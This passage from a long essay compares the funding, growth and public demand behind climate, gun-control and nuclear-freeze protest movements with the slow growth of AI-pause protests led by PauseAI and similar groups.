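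Schools also made strikes easier to organize, because hundreds of students who knew one another were in the same building on the same day. Classmates mattered in the Hong Kong experiment too, but a school strike can spread through a class without anyone paying for it.

Even so, climate organizers got a small share of climate philanthropy. Osuri's *Charities Warm to Climate* reports that American foundations gave $897 million to climate causes in 2008, up from $240 million in 2007. 350.org's income in 2009 was about 0.2% of the 2008 total. Grassroots groups received a similar share of AI safety giving in 2025, about 0.27%. The comparison is rough because 350.org was only one of several climate groups that organized the public, and 1Sky had twice its income.

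The Rockefeller Brothers Fund grants on Morningstar's list that clearly went to 350.org add up to $375,000, about 1% of the $38.5 million the fund spent on climate between 2005 and 2010. If Coefficient Giving had given PauseAI 1% of its 2025 AI safety grants, PauseAI would have received $4 million, more than the largest budget it has proposed. A funder can therefore pay for a protest group and still give nearly all its money to policy work.

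### The cap-and-trade campaign

While these groups were starting out, much richer environmental organizations used an insider strategy to seek a national climate law and failed. Their cap-and-trade bill would have set a yearly limit on carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol argues that the campaign relied on bargaining among elites and had no organized public to defend it.

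The bargaining took place in the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of company heads and leaders of large environmental groups. Members paid $100,000 a year and negotiated the details of a bill in advance. They counted on the companies to deliver Republican votes, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013). The House passed a climate bill 219 to 212 in June 2009. No Senate Republican would support any version, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up in July 2010.

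The climate campaign had enough money. Foundations had committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to ClimateWorks, a new foundation that worked on climate change worldwide, and Skocpol thinks donors spent more preparing for the climate bill than for the health care law that Congress passed in March 2010. But the health campaign had Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups with local members in the districts of dozens of Democrats. Most groups on its steering committee had to commit two staff members and at least $500,000 in money and other help. Skocpol argues that these local groups kept pressing Democrats to finish the health bill after the party lost a crucial Senate seat in January 2010, while the climate bill had no comparable groups behind it.

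The climate campaign spent heavily on reaching the public, which complicates the parallel with AI safety. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80 million to $100 million a year. Another campaign, Clean Energy Works, reportedly sent about 200 field organizers to 28 states and spent about $50 million on advertising. It had at least 13 times as many organizers as the combined staff of the two PauseAI organizations. Even so, no mass movement for the climate bill appeared.

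Supporters of the low-demand explanation could reasonably cite this as a well-funded campaign that stayed small. But Skocpol argues that most of the money went into vague advertisements, and that many of the organizers staged events for the media. Just before the House vote, only 24% of people in a national poll said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Clean Energy Works also began only after the House had passed the bill, so its organizers had about a year to build support for legislation that others had already written. This was a poor test of grassroots organizing, but it should caution AI safety funders who think that hiring organizers in a hurry will produce a movement.

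### Replies to Skocpol

Eric Pooley, a senior official at the Environmental Defense Fund, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that campaigners had always wanted both insiders and public pressure. He wrote that the 2008 election had given them a brief chance to pass a law, with no time to build a traditional movement. He had also watched activists try to organize in the states with limited success and concluded that conditions "simply weren't ripe".

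Pooley's reply is a low-demand explanation from someone who saw the work firsthand. He also had a reason to defend the strategy, since his employer was a leading member of the coalition. Step It Up's 1,400 events in 2007 suggest that many people were willing to demonstrate about the climate, but it is unclear whether enough of them lived in the states of wavering senators.

McKibben largely agreed with Skocpol. In Grist's *Beyond baby steps* he wrote that the insider route had been worth trying, but that the lobbyists had no real grassroots movement to call on, so senators knew the lobbyists could neither punish nor reward anyone. He too had an interest in this answer, as a founder of 350.org, which built such movements. He wrote that 350.org began organizing months after the bill failed, though it had started in 2008 and held an international day of action in 2009. So a young grassroots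 movement existed during the Senate fight, but it was either too weak to save the bill or not much interested in it.

Joe Romm, a climate blogger at a Democratic think tank, put most of the blame on the bill's opponents and the media. He wrote in Grist that, among the bill's supporters, he blamed President Obama most. He thought the biggest avoidable mistake was not using a budget procedure that needs only 51 Senate votes instead of 60, and he would have chosen that procedure over a grassroots campaign. Skocpol replied in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out the procedure for climate legislation. She thought only pressure from voters in their states could change their minds.

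In the most damaging reply, a Time writer pointed out that health reform also passed through backroom deals, and that Skocpol offered no evidence that the local groups had changed a single vote. She herself had reported that the Washington insiders she interviewed dismissed those groups. He argued that the climate bill failed because Democrats from coal and oil states would never vote for it. He also noted that the 2009 economic stimulus put $90 billion into clean energy without any popular mobilization.

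He is right that Skocpol didn't prove that organizing passed the health law. But her study shows that a very well-funded insider campaign can fail to pass a law and also leave no organized public to try again. AI safety funders run a similar risk if they mainly support research and lobbying. A treaty to pause AI would be even harder to pass than the climate bill, because two thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

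Some of the money moved toward organizing afterward. Lee Wasserman, director of the Rockefeller Family Fund, was on the panel that discussed Skocpol's study at Harvard in February 2013, and his fund later became one of Sunrise's early supporters. The study may not have changed his mind, since the fund had already funded 350.org in 2008.

### Whether the climate groups needed money

Step It Up and Sunrise suggest that a movement can start without a large budget. Climate funders also preferred established organizations. In the year before Sunrise became prominent, the Environmental Defense Fund raised $223 million, more than 200 times as much as Sunrise. Lawrence said that some funders found grassroots organizing "a little foreign". The climate marches were large despite this preference, so it does not seem to be enough on its own to keep protests small.

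The same history weakens the claim that PauseAI has had a fair chance to attract marchers and has shown that few people will march. The climate groups could reach far more people than their own budgets allowed, because older organizations had already found and trained many of them. After some success, the climate groups also received much more money than PauseAI ever has. Lower demand could explain PauseAI's slower growth, but without these advantages it would have grown slowly even if demand had been as high as it was for the climate groups.

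The best support here for the low-demand explanation comes from small donors. Individuals, not foundations, made 9,040 pledges to Extinction Rebellion's legal fund and signed up as Sunrise's 1,140 monthly donors. PauseAI was short of money in mid-2026, although a surge of small gifts on the scale of Sunrise's would have covered most of its smallest proposed budget. PauseAI may not have asked enough people, but donating online is much easier than marching, so a shortage of donors suggests low public demand.

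Protest over AI can also spread without much foundation money. In a 2026 article for Common Dreams, the Climate Emergency Fund counted 833 active groups opposing data centers in 49 American states, more than twice as many as before, and said they had almost no institutional funding. The fund was asking other donors to support these groups, so it had a reason to describe them as promising and short of money. But data center opponents can organize their neighbors around a specific building and its hearings, while PauseAI US's local groups have to persuade people to worry about systems that nobody has built yet.

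## How fast young protest movements grow

AI protests have stayed small for three years. That is slow growth compared with the famous youth movements of 2018 and 2019, which went from a few people to huge crowds in months, but it is typical of climate protest as a whole and fast compared with animal rights. Much of the difference comes from which date you treat as the start of each movement.

### When the clock starts

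The People's Climate March brought an estimated 311,000 people to New York on 21 September 2014. It took place 26 years after the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun, about eight years after an early wave of climate protests, six years after 350.org started, and four months after 350.org and the campaign network Avaaz announced the march. The march could therefore be an example of slow or fast growth, depending on which of these events is taken as the start.

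The table applies three starting points to other protests. It uses Hansen's testimony as the first warning about the climate and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as the first about AI, although there were earlier warnings about both. It uses a wave that began in Sweden in November 2006 to represent early climate protests.

| Protest | Since the public warning | Since early protests on the issue | Since the group or campaign began |
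|---|---|---|---|
| People's Climate March, September 2014 | 26 years | 8 years | 6 years |
| March for Our Lives, March 2018 | no clear date | 18 years | 5 weeks |
| School climate strikes, March 2019 | 31 years | 12 years | 7 months |
| Extinction Rebellion in London, April 2019 | 31 years | 12 years | 6 months |
| AI protests, no large march by November 2026 | 12 years | 3½ years | 3½ years |

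PauseAI is as old as AI safety protest itself, whereas the fast-growing groups were all founded after people had been protesting about their issues for at least a decade. Measuring growth from a group's founding therefore makes AI protest look slower than it is. Measuring from the first warning about AI starts too early, because for years hardly anyone tried to organize a protest.

Even when measured from the first protest, which is probably the fairest starting point, climate protest grew faster than AI protest has. Tens of thousands of people marched at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, three years after the Swedish wave began, although large environmental organizations helped bring them there.

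### Fridays for Future

Greta Thunberg began her strike alone on 20 August 2018. *Protest for a future* (Wahlström, Kocyba et al., 2019) reports that people joined her strike in 19 places around Sweden on 2 November, but that the weekly gatherings in Stockholm never drew more than a couple of hundred people. It adds that one of the main organizers in Stockholm hoped for more than 1,000 people at the first global strike, on 15 March 2019, and expected fewer, but 3,000 to 5,000 came.

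| Date | Stockholm | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2018 | 1 | 1 |
| Weekly strikes before March 2019 | a couple of hundred at most | no count found |
| 15 March 2019 | 3,000–5,000 | about 1.6 million |
| 20–27 September 2019 | 40,000–50,000 | up to 7.6 million |

The September numbers come from *Protest for a future II* (de Moor, Uba and colleagues, 2020). The worldwide total covers a whole week of events, so someone who marched on both Fridays counts twice. Other estimates are closer to 6 million, which is still nearly four times the March total. Organizers had asked adults to join this time, which helped raise turnout. In Germany, turnout rose from about 300,000 in March to 1.4 million in September, according to Clean Energy Wire's *“Fridays for Future” strikes have expanded far beyond just students*.

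Growth was uneven even within this movement. Between the March and September protests that the researchers surveyed, turnout in Brussels fell from at least 30,000 to 15,000. In September they estimated 700 people in Bucharest and counted 136 in Oslo, fewer than at some AI marches. Global Climate Strike, the organizers' own site, lists 300 for all of Malta on 20 September. Someone who watched only one of these places could have concluded that the movement was failing.

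Thunberg's strike also followed several attempts that are now mostly forgotten. In November 2015, students in more than 100 countries held a climate strike that drew over 50,000 people, but it did not become a weekly movement. In the spring of 2018, Bo Thorén of the local group Fossil Free Dalsland suggested a school strike to other Swedish environmental organizations. The Spanish magazine La Marea reports that they didn't like the idea. Thunberg took it up, and has said that it was partly inspired by American students protesting against gun violence.

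Other young climate activists had attracted attention before Greta Thunberg. A reporter writing for Common Dreams (2019) had already profiled Zero Hour, a youth climate campaign led by 16-year-old Jamie Margolin, and covered a lawsuit by young people against the US government. The reporter ignored several invitations to hear Thunberg speak in late 2018, a few months before the first global strike.

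### Extinction Rebellion

Extinction Rebellion launched publicly on 31 October 2018, when more than 1,000 people gathered in London's Parliament Square and police arrested 15. On 17 November several thousand people blocked five bridges over the Thames, and police made more than 70 arrests. In April 2019 the group occupied several places in central London for about a week and a half, and police made more than 1,100 arrests.

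Arrests rose more than 70-fold in under six months. Police record each arrest, so these counts are more reliable than most crowd estimates, but they don't measure turnout. Many protesters avoided arrest, and the total also depended on when police decided to clear the roads.

Extinction Rebellion started at more than three times the size of London's AI march in February 2026. It didn't have to grow from 20 people under its own name, partly because some of its founders had worked together in Rising Up!, a small network of activists. In 2017, a Rising Up! campaign blocked London roads over air pollution but didn't become a mass movement. The founders had several years of practice before the six months in which they became famous.

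### Slow growth

Climate protest had been rising and falling for years by then. Wahlström and colleagues list Swedish protests tied to the climate talks in Nairobi in 2006, national Climate Walks in 2007 and 2008, and the trip to Copenhagen in 2009. There were fewer large protests from 2010 to 2012, but another wave began in 2013. In 2012, a forecaster who extended the trend since 2009 would have predicted that the movement would die out, but the People's Climate March took place two years later.

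More than 1,500 organizations endorsed the 2014 People's Climate March in New York, so it could recruit from their existing members. In November 2015, marches in 175 countries drew an estimated 785,000 people. The next People's Climate March, in Washington in April 2017, drew about 200,000, fewer than in New York, even though President Trump was by then reversing American climate policy.

The animal rights movement has grown much more slowly. Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation*, the book that did most to start the modern movement, in 1975. In 1990 about 24,000 people marched for animals in Washington, but a second march there in 1996 drew only about 3,000. Yearly marches in London had reached about 10,000 people by 2018, according to organizers. The movement grew in some places, but after four decades it was still far smaller than climate protest.

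Animal Rebellion copied a method that had just worked. Activists founded it in London in June 2019 as an affiliate of Extinction Rebellion, with a similar name and similar civil disobedience. It never came close to Extinction Rebellion's numbers, and now, called Animal Rising, it has about 100 organizers. Since the two groups used much the same tactics in the same city, the difference supports the view that public demand for animal rights protest is low. But Animal Rebellion also had less money, and Extinction Rebellion had probably already recruited many of the people who were willing to be arrested.

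### Growth after a shock

On 14 February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Survivors called for a march on Washington, and on 24 March, less than six weeks after the shooting, between one and two million people took part in March for Our Lives across the United States. Estimates for Washington alone range from about 200,000 to 800,000.

Nobody could recruit that many people one at a time in six weeks. The shooting gave millions of people a reason to protest at the same moment, and they learned from the news where to go, much as Belgians did from newspapers before the White March. When a movement grows by recruitment instead, people come because someone asks them, some of them return, and those who return bring others, so turnout at each protest depends heavily on the one before.

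But a shock alone is often not enough. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, but a march for gun control in Washington the next month drew only thousands. By the time of the Parkland shooting in 2018, activists had already built much of what a large march needs. There were more gun control groups, some founded in response to Sandy Hook. The Parkland survivors were also old enough to speak and organize for themselves, and celebrities pledged about $2 million to their march within days.

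Crowds that gather after a shock are also hard to keep. March for Our Lives called people back to Washington in June 2022, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, and tens of thousands came, far fewer than in 2018. If AI protests grow suddenly after a disaster, the size of the first march will be weak evidence that the movement has grown. Turnout six months later, once the disaster is out of the news, would be better evidence.

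Fridays for Future fits the recruitment pattern better, although a hot summer and a major United Nations climate report also kept the issue in the news in 2018. In the Stockholm survey of March 2019, about two thirds of school students said someone had asked them to come, and 87% had asked someone else. Few gave the invitation as a reason for going. People may not notice how much an invitation matters, so surveys of marchers' motives could underestimate the effect of organizing. About 84 students answered these questions, so the percentages are rough.

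De Moor and colleagues found that friends and schoolmates still did most of the recruiting in September, but that more people were coming alone, including about a quarter of adults. The strikes had become so well known that some people no longer needed a friend to bring them. AI protests still seem to be at the earlier stage, when nearly everyone who attends knows someone else who is going.

### The groups nobody remembers

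The fast cases here, like the climate groups' budgets, are subject to survivorship bias because people mostly study movements that grew. If other teenagers sat outside a parliament in 2018 and gave up in October, hardly anyone wrote about them. This bias makes slow starts look worse than they are.

Earth Strike is one of the few failed protest movements that left a record. It began in November 2018 after a Reddit user called for a general strike "to save the planet". Its organizers planned a worldwide general strike for 27 September 2019. Millions of people protested that week, but most came for the school strikes, and there was no global general strike. Earth Strike started within three months of both Thunberg's protest and Extinction Rebellion, with the same cause and the same news coverage, but few people now remember it.

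The bias also affects what a slow start tells us about a group's future. Suppose that 1,000 protest groups start and 20 eventually become large, 14 of them within a year and the other six after their third year. Suppose also that 600 groups close within three years. Then 386 small groups are left, and six of them will grow:

6 ÷ 386 = 1.6%

In this invented example, a new group's chance of becoming large is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Although 70% of the groups that became large did so within a year, a group that is still small after three years has almost as good a chance as a new one. Its chance would be much lower if fewer groups had closed. To know the real odds, we would need a record of the groups that failed.

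For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson took a random sample of 53 American protest groups that were active between 1800 and 1945, including many that failed. About half of them won some of what they wanted. But he didn't measure how fast the groups grew, and he found them in historical writing, which tends to leave out groups that never had more than 20 members.

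A better study is now possible in the United States, because the Crowd Counting Consortium has recorded both small and large protests since 2017. Researchers could list every group that held its first protest in 2017 or 2018, then find the largest crowd each drew in its first and fifth years. They would have to account for the pandemic, but the results would show how often a group that draws 300 people in its third year ever draws 10,000.

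### Whether large protests need small ones

In early 2025, AI safety supporters argued about this on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers write. The dispute began with *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a post arguing that PauseAI was protesting too early. According to the post, a protest works by showing people that many others share their concern, which brings more of them to the next one. It says most people had no opinion about extinction risk yet, so the movement should inform the public first and march later. It also warns that small marches might even make the cause look fringe.

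A footnote gives a simple model. The first protest consists of people who will come with no support at all. The second adds those who will come once they have seen the size of the first, and so on. Suppose that 100 people will come in any case, another 100 will come after a protest of 100, and another 100 after a protest of 200. Suppose also that 20,000 people will come only after a protest of 500. Turnout then goes:

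100 → 200 → 300 → 300 → 300

The protests stop growing at 300 people, although more than 20,000 are willing to join under the right conditions. Repeating the same march won't help. But if a shocking event or a good organizer brings 200 extra people just once, the crowd reaches 500 and the next one can reach 20,300. In this model, small protests are useful up to a point, and protests can stall for a long time even when many more people are willing to join.

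An organizer of the San Francisco protests disagreed with the post, saying that "small protests are the only way to get to big protests". When someone asked for numbers, the organizer said turnout in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40 people while the group added locations.

Another reader offered a counterexample from Germany. He had joined internet freedom protests connected with SOPA, an American copyright bill, and protests against Stuttgart 21, a huge railway station project in his hometown. He didn't remember months of small protests before the big ones. In his experience, large protests follow heavy coverage in the news and on social media. He also thought that a protest movement that hasn't grown for many months is unlikely to start growing.

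The internet protests are a fairly good example, since the German marches against the ACTA treaty also came as a surprise. But German groups had held marches against surveillance since 2006, and by 2007 these drew thousands of people to Berlin. Stuttgart 21 is a worse example, because weekly demonstrations against the station began with a handful of people in the fall of 2009 and took a year to reach tens of thousands. Someone who joined in the summer of 2010 could easily have missed the small early demonstrations.

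The organizer's claim is also too strong, since the first March for Our Lives and the first White March were enormous. The organizer later defended a weaker claim, that some kind of organizing always comes before a big protest. This is probably true of most cases but hard to test, because anyone who looks back far enough will find an earlier group working on something related.

A third, more useful argument in the same discussion came from a reader who said that small groups matter because they are ready when an event suddenly makes people care. After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany had mass protests against nuclear power, which the reader attributed to its strong environmental movement. The reader also said that other countries had almost no protests, but Japan had large ones within months. Still, Germany was 9,000 kilometers from the reactors, so its protests are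 hard to explain without the groups that already existed there.

Thirteen months after the organizer described turnout as constant, nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco, at least five times as many as before. The prediction that a stalled movement probably won't grow was wrong in this case. However, a new group, Stop the AI Race, had called the march, and many of the marchers had never come to PauseAI's protests. The small protests did not simply grow into the larger one, though they may have helped bring it about in other ways.

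### AI protest among the fast and slow cases

AI protest has grown far more slowly than Fridays for Future, Extinction Rebellion or March for Our Lives, and more slowly than the nuclear freeze campaign, which held its large march in June 1982. Organizers who expect a million people next year because Greta Thunberg drew that many are relying on a very unusual case. The comparison with animal rights is also less encouraging than it may seem. AI protest is young enough that it could still grow like the faster movements or like animal rights.

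Calendar time may also be the wrong measure, because a movement that holds few protests has few chances to build on earlier ones. Between mid-September 2018 and the global strike on 15 March 2019, Thunberg's movement had 27 Fridays on which to protest. To grow from one person to 4,000 in Stockholm over those 27 weeks, turnout had to rise by an average of about 36% from each protest to the next. PauseAI UK and its partners held about four London protests after the one in May 2024. If turnout rose from 20 to 300 over those four, it roughly doubled each time.

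London's AI protests have grown faster per protest than Stockholm's school strikes did, but much more slowly per month. The per-protest comparison makes the AI protests look somewhat better than they should, because a group that marches twice a year can spend months recruiting for each march. Stockholm's growth of 36% a week is also only an average. Its strikes stayed at a couple of hundred people or fewer, then grew about twentyfold on one day, when students around the world were also striking. The weekly strikes had kept the protest visible until then.

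If London's protests doubled every seven months, as PauseAI UK roughly estimates, a crowd of 300 in November 2026 would grow to 10,000 in about three years and to 100,000 by late 2031. That would be a little over eight years after the first AI protest, about as long as climate protest took to grow from the wave of 2006 to the People's Climate March. This illustration is not a forecast, but it shows that a normal pace for a social movement could be much too slow for people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

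A weekly protest in one city would help show whether low demand or little spending on organizing is keeping turnout down. PauseAI could gather outside the same AI company every Friday for six months and record how many people were new and who had invited them. This would require little beyond one organizer's time. If the same 30 people were still coming at the end, despite serious recruiting, low demand would be the more likely explanation, at least in that city.

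## The nuclear freeze campaign, 1980 to 1984

The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest historical match for the campaign to pause AI. Its supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A freeze, like an AI pause, would have halted a technological race by mutual agreement. Most Americans told pollsters they favored a freeze, and the nuclear war that supporters feared had not happened.

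Unlike the AI campaign, the nuclear freeze campaign held the largest political rally in US history up to then, a little over two years after it began. Most of the big foundation grants came later, so they can't explain the turnout. But churches and older peace groups had provided people to work on the campaign from the start, and the Reagan administration had frightened the public by talking about fighting a nuclear war.

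### From a proposal to the New York march

Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, had been giving talks to peace groups since 1975. Some of them wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons on its own. In December 1979 she told them that most Americans would agree if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too, according to *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* by the historian Lawrence Wittner. In April 1980 her institute and three religious peace groups published her proposal, the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". Stop the AI Race's conditional demand to the labs' CEOs follows the same logic.

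The first vote on a freeze took place that November in western Massachusetts. Randy Kehler, a longtime peace activist, and other volunteers had spent nine months collecting 12,000 signatures to get it on the ballot, according to the historian Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. The freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Ronald Reagan carried when he won the presidency the same day. Kehler had started in January, before Forsberg published the Call, because he was interested in a Republican senator's freeze amendment. Several people were promoting much the same idea at once, which suggests that some demand for it already existed.

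Kehler became the campaign's first national coordinator. The organizers turned down offers of space from East Coast peace groups and put the national office in St. Louis to appeal to mainstream Americans. By 1983 the campaign also had a Washington office, whose address appears on a letter to members of Congress held in the Reagan Library.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1980 | Forsberg and three peace groups publish the Call | |
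| November 1980 | Votes in western Massachusetts | 59 of 62 towns in favor |
| March 1981 | First national conference, in Washington | |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 in favor |
| 12 June 1982 | March in New York | 500,000 to 1 million people |
| September 1982 | Wisconsin referendum | in favor |
| November 1982 | Referendums in nine other states | 8 of 9 in favor |
| Spring 1983 | House of Representatives votes on a freeze resolution | 278 votes in favor |
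| November 1984 | Reagan wins re-election | |

Estimates of the New York crowd differ by a factor of two. Wittner gives nearly a million, and Facing South (1982) reported "up to a million". David Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, also gives a million, but the Foreign Policy Association names him among the march's key organizers. In a 1987 interview with the broadcaster WGBH, Forsberg spoke of half a million people in Central Park. She may have been speaking loosely, but she had no reason to understate the crowd. Even half a million is 1,250 times the highest count for any march for an AI pause.

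The march took place 26 months after Forsberg published the Call. When PauseAI had existed for about that long, in the summer of 2025, its protest outside Google DeepMind drew a few dozen people. The comparison is a little unfair to PauseAI, because Americans had been campaigning against nuclear weapons since 1945. The United Nations was also holding a special session on disarmament in New York in June 1982, which gave the march's organizers an obvious time and place.

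Very few of the people who favored a freeze marched for it. Support averaged 72% in 1982 polls, or about 120 million adults, so between one in 120 and one in 240 of them joined the New York march. The rate for the Dutch peace demonstration was one in 20, in a much smaller country. The rate for AI is far lower. If 150 million Americans want a slowdown, a march of 400 draws about one in 375,000 of them.

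People could also support the freeze without marching. Vermonters could vote for it at the town meetings they already held every March. More than 2.3 million Americans signed the campaign's petitions, and over 11 million voted for a freeze in 1982. Claudia Kemper's *More Than a FREEZE* reports that local organizers in California collected more than 700,000 valid signatures in a few months, twice as many as they needed. Signing a petition is easy, but someone has to stand outside a supermarket and ask, so these numbers are evidence of a great many active volunteers. By mid-1982 the campaign was established in three quarters of congressional districts.

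Congress was harder to win over. A freeze resolution narrowly failed in 1982 after Reagan lobbied heavily against it. The House passed one in the spring of 1983, after more than 40 hours of debate, but amendments had made it only advisory. That May, the House also approved $625 million for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Republican-majority Senate rejected a similar freeze resolution.

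### Which came first, the grants or the crowds

Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant*, an unsympathetic account, says a handful of major donors were "at the heart of these efforts", but the spending it reports for the years before the march is modest. Three foundations, Ford and two Rockefeller funds, spent about $7 million from 1974 to 1982 to build up antinuclear groups. That averages just under $800,000 a year, or roughly $3 million to $4 million a year in 2025 dollars. This is still more than the perhaps $1.5 million that all the grassroots AI groups together spent in 2025, though some of the antinuclear groups did research rather than organizing.

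One such research group, the Center for Defense Information, had a budget of about $300,000 in the late 1970s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Anti-Defense Lobby Part 1*, a report critical of such groups. The Ploughshares Fund, which now gives more to peace groups than any other foundation, started only in 1981.

Foundations gave much more money after the march. The Christian Science Monitor's *Grants grow, but most schools pay for peace studies themselves* reports that foundation grants for preventing war rose by over 200% between 1982 and 1984, to $52 million. The Carnegie Corporation of New York began its nuclear work in 1983. The MacArthur Foundation set up its program in 1984, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, and committed $25 million over three years. Physics Today's *MacArthur doubles the money for research on arms control* says this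 commitment roughly doubled yearly foundation spending on international security. That implies a much smaller total than the Monitor's, so the two totals must cover different things. Both articles place the increase after the march.

| Period | Donors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1982 | Ford and two Rockefeller funds | about $7 million over the whole period |
| 1982 | all private foundations | at most about $17 million |
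| 1984 | at least 74 private foundations | $52 million |
| Three years from the mid-1980s | MacArthur alone | $25 million |

The 1982 figure follows from the Monitor's, since a rise of more than 200% means grants more than tripled. But $17 million (nearly $60 million in 2025 dollars) is not a trivial amount, and foundations may have paid some of it before June.

Most of the foundation money probably went to experts. A 1985 survey found that almost three quarters went to think tanks and similar groups. If the split was the same in 1982, a little over a quarter, or at most about $5 million, paid for public information, exchanges between citizens and similar work. AI safety funders have favored experts far more heavily.

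The peace funders had similar doubts about mass protests. An official at the Sloan Foundation told the Monitor that "we don't consider ourselves part of the peace movement." Fritz Mosher of Carnegie said that after giving so much to scholars, the foundation had to ask who would pay attention to them. It then gave a grant to a magazine that could explain the research to ordinary readers.

Yearly figures for the national office's staff and budget would be the best evidence of how much paid organizing came before the march, but none turned up. The State Historical Society of Missouri's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign Records, 1980-1988* lists financial reports among the campaign's papers, so a researcher could probably find the figures there.

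Most of the local groups had little money. Colwell and Bond (1994), in *American Peace Movement Organizations*, surveyed more than 400 peace groups in 1988. The smaller groups had a median of 63 members and spent a median of $6,250 a year, while the larger groups spent a median of $85,000. Some groups may have had more money in 1982, because the survey took place six years after the march, when the movement was already shrinking.

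One millionaire, the Democratic donor Harold Willens, joined the California campaign in 1981, before the votes, and brought it money and press attention. But he wanted a narrower resolution than Forsberg did, without her demand to move military money to civilian uses, and he annoyed activists who preferred the campaign's grassroots style. His money probably helped in California, although the freeze also won in eight other states.

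Older organizations gave the campaign staff and organizing help, which were more useful than early grants. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group that had helped publish the Call, employed a disarmament coordinator, Terry Provance. Riverside Church in Manhattan had a disarmament program whose leaders included Cora Weiss. Both helped organize the New York march. Most major American religious bodies endorsed the freeze, apart from fundamentalist denominations.

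Doctors also supported the freeze. Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician, helped revive Physicians for Social Responsibility, which told audiences what a nuclear war would do. In the Montana Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Human Services Committee* (1983), a family doctor testifies for a freeze resolution by comparing nuclear war to an epidemic without a cure. The next speaker represents the state's association of churches.

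Two months before the march, a separate nonprofit held Ground Zero Week, with talks, films and vigils in 650 communities. Roger Molander, who had worked on nuclear weapons at the White House under three presidents, had founded the nonprofit to teach people about the effects of nuclear war. The freeze campaign didn't pay for any of this, but it could recruit from the audiences.

The freeze campaign's largest grants came after its largest crowd, as in the civil rights movement, but older groups already had staff and meeting places before then. This suggests that a protest movement can grow without big foundation grants. Somebody may still have to pay for organizing, since churches and peace groups had been doing that for years.

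### Fear of nuclear war under Reagan

Americans wanted the arms race to end well before they marched against it. Kemper cites research that found their opinions about nuclear weapons barely changed between the Second World War and the end of the 1980s. In 1980 the public was fairly hawkish. Support for SALT II, an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union, had dropped sharply, and more people wanted higher military spending. Americans were also more afraid of war.

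Official statements then made the danger seem closer. President Carter had made limited nuclear war part of American policy in a 1980 directive that leaked almost immediately, but Reagan's officials discussed it far more openly. The sociologist David Meyer writes in *How to Save the World* that Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told Congress that the United States needed enough nuclear forces to "prevail" in a conflict. In August 1981 the administration announced that it would produce neutron bombs, which critics said would kill people but spare property.

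By the end of Reagan's first year, more than half of Americans in one poll saw him as a nuclear risk-taker. In a Newsweek poll in March 1982, a third said his policies were making nuclear war more likely, and 60% favored a freeze. Yet 43% had not heard of the freeze campaign, so some supporters of a freeze had had no contact with its organizers. Support averaged 72% across six polls that year.

These polls measured whether people agreed with the freeze, not how much it mattered to them. The best hint of how much it mattered is an April 1982 White House memo, quoted by Maar, in which an aide, Red Cavaney, warned that the issue was likely to crowd out virtually everything except jobs. If he was right, the freeze ranked much higher with the public than AI did in 2025. One aide's prediction is weaker evidence than a poll, though he had no obvious reason to overstate the movement's importance.

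Reagan's statements also make the order of the grants and the protests harder to interpret. The Monitor reports that the same talk of limited nuclear war prompted foundations to give. Frightened people could march within months, while foundations took longer (MacArthur's board spent two years planning its program). The largest grants came too late to have caused the New York crowd, but this doesn't prove that the crowd attracted them, because fear may have caused both.

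*Peace Protest and Policy* (Meyer, 1993) notes that small groups protested against nuclear weapons constantly for four decades, and policy was fairly stable, but the number of people who joined them rose and fell enormously. This favors the low-demand explanation, because if organizers were always there, something else must have caused the changes in turnout.

Meyer thinks the politics changed. As long as experts who want restraint feel that the government listens to them, they work through official channels. When they start losing, as they did when SALT II failed, they turn to the public for help, and their warnings carry authority. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* also attributes the rapid growth in support to frustration with the lack of progress in arms control talks. Organizers are still necessary, and Meyer says they must keep groups alive in quiet periods so that they can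 use such a moment when it comes.

### Why protest fell while support stayed high

The campaign's decline is a second test of the two explanations, and it counts against the simplest form of each. Support for a freeze still averaged 72% in five polls in 1983, and in 1984 more than 80% of Americans wanted the two superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons. Foundation grants had more than tripled in two years. If either support in polls or total funding determined turnout, the protests of 1984 should have been at least as large as those of 1982, but no later freeze protest came near the size of the New York march.

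The low-investment explanation could still be right if the new money bought little organizing, which is plausible because most of it went to think tanks. So could the low-demand explanation, if people still wanted a freeze but no longer thought they needed to march for one. The ACTA protests faded in a similar way.

Meyer favors that second account. He argues that protest declines when the government appears able to manage the problem again, even if it hasn't solved it, and he rejects the idea that people just got tired. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he promised to negotiate. Military spending kept rising and NATO put new missiles in Europe, but the danger sounded less immediate.

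The dates don't fit this account well. Reagan made his first such statement two months before the New York march and seven months before the November referendums. Softer statements alone evidently didn't keep people at home, at least at first. People may have needed time to believe him, or, as Meyer suggests, the effect may have come from several changes together.

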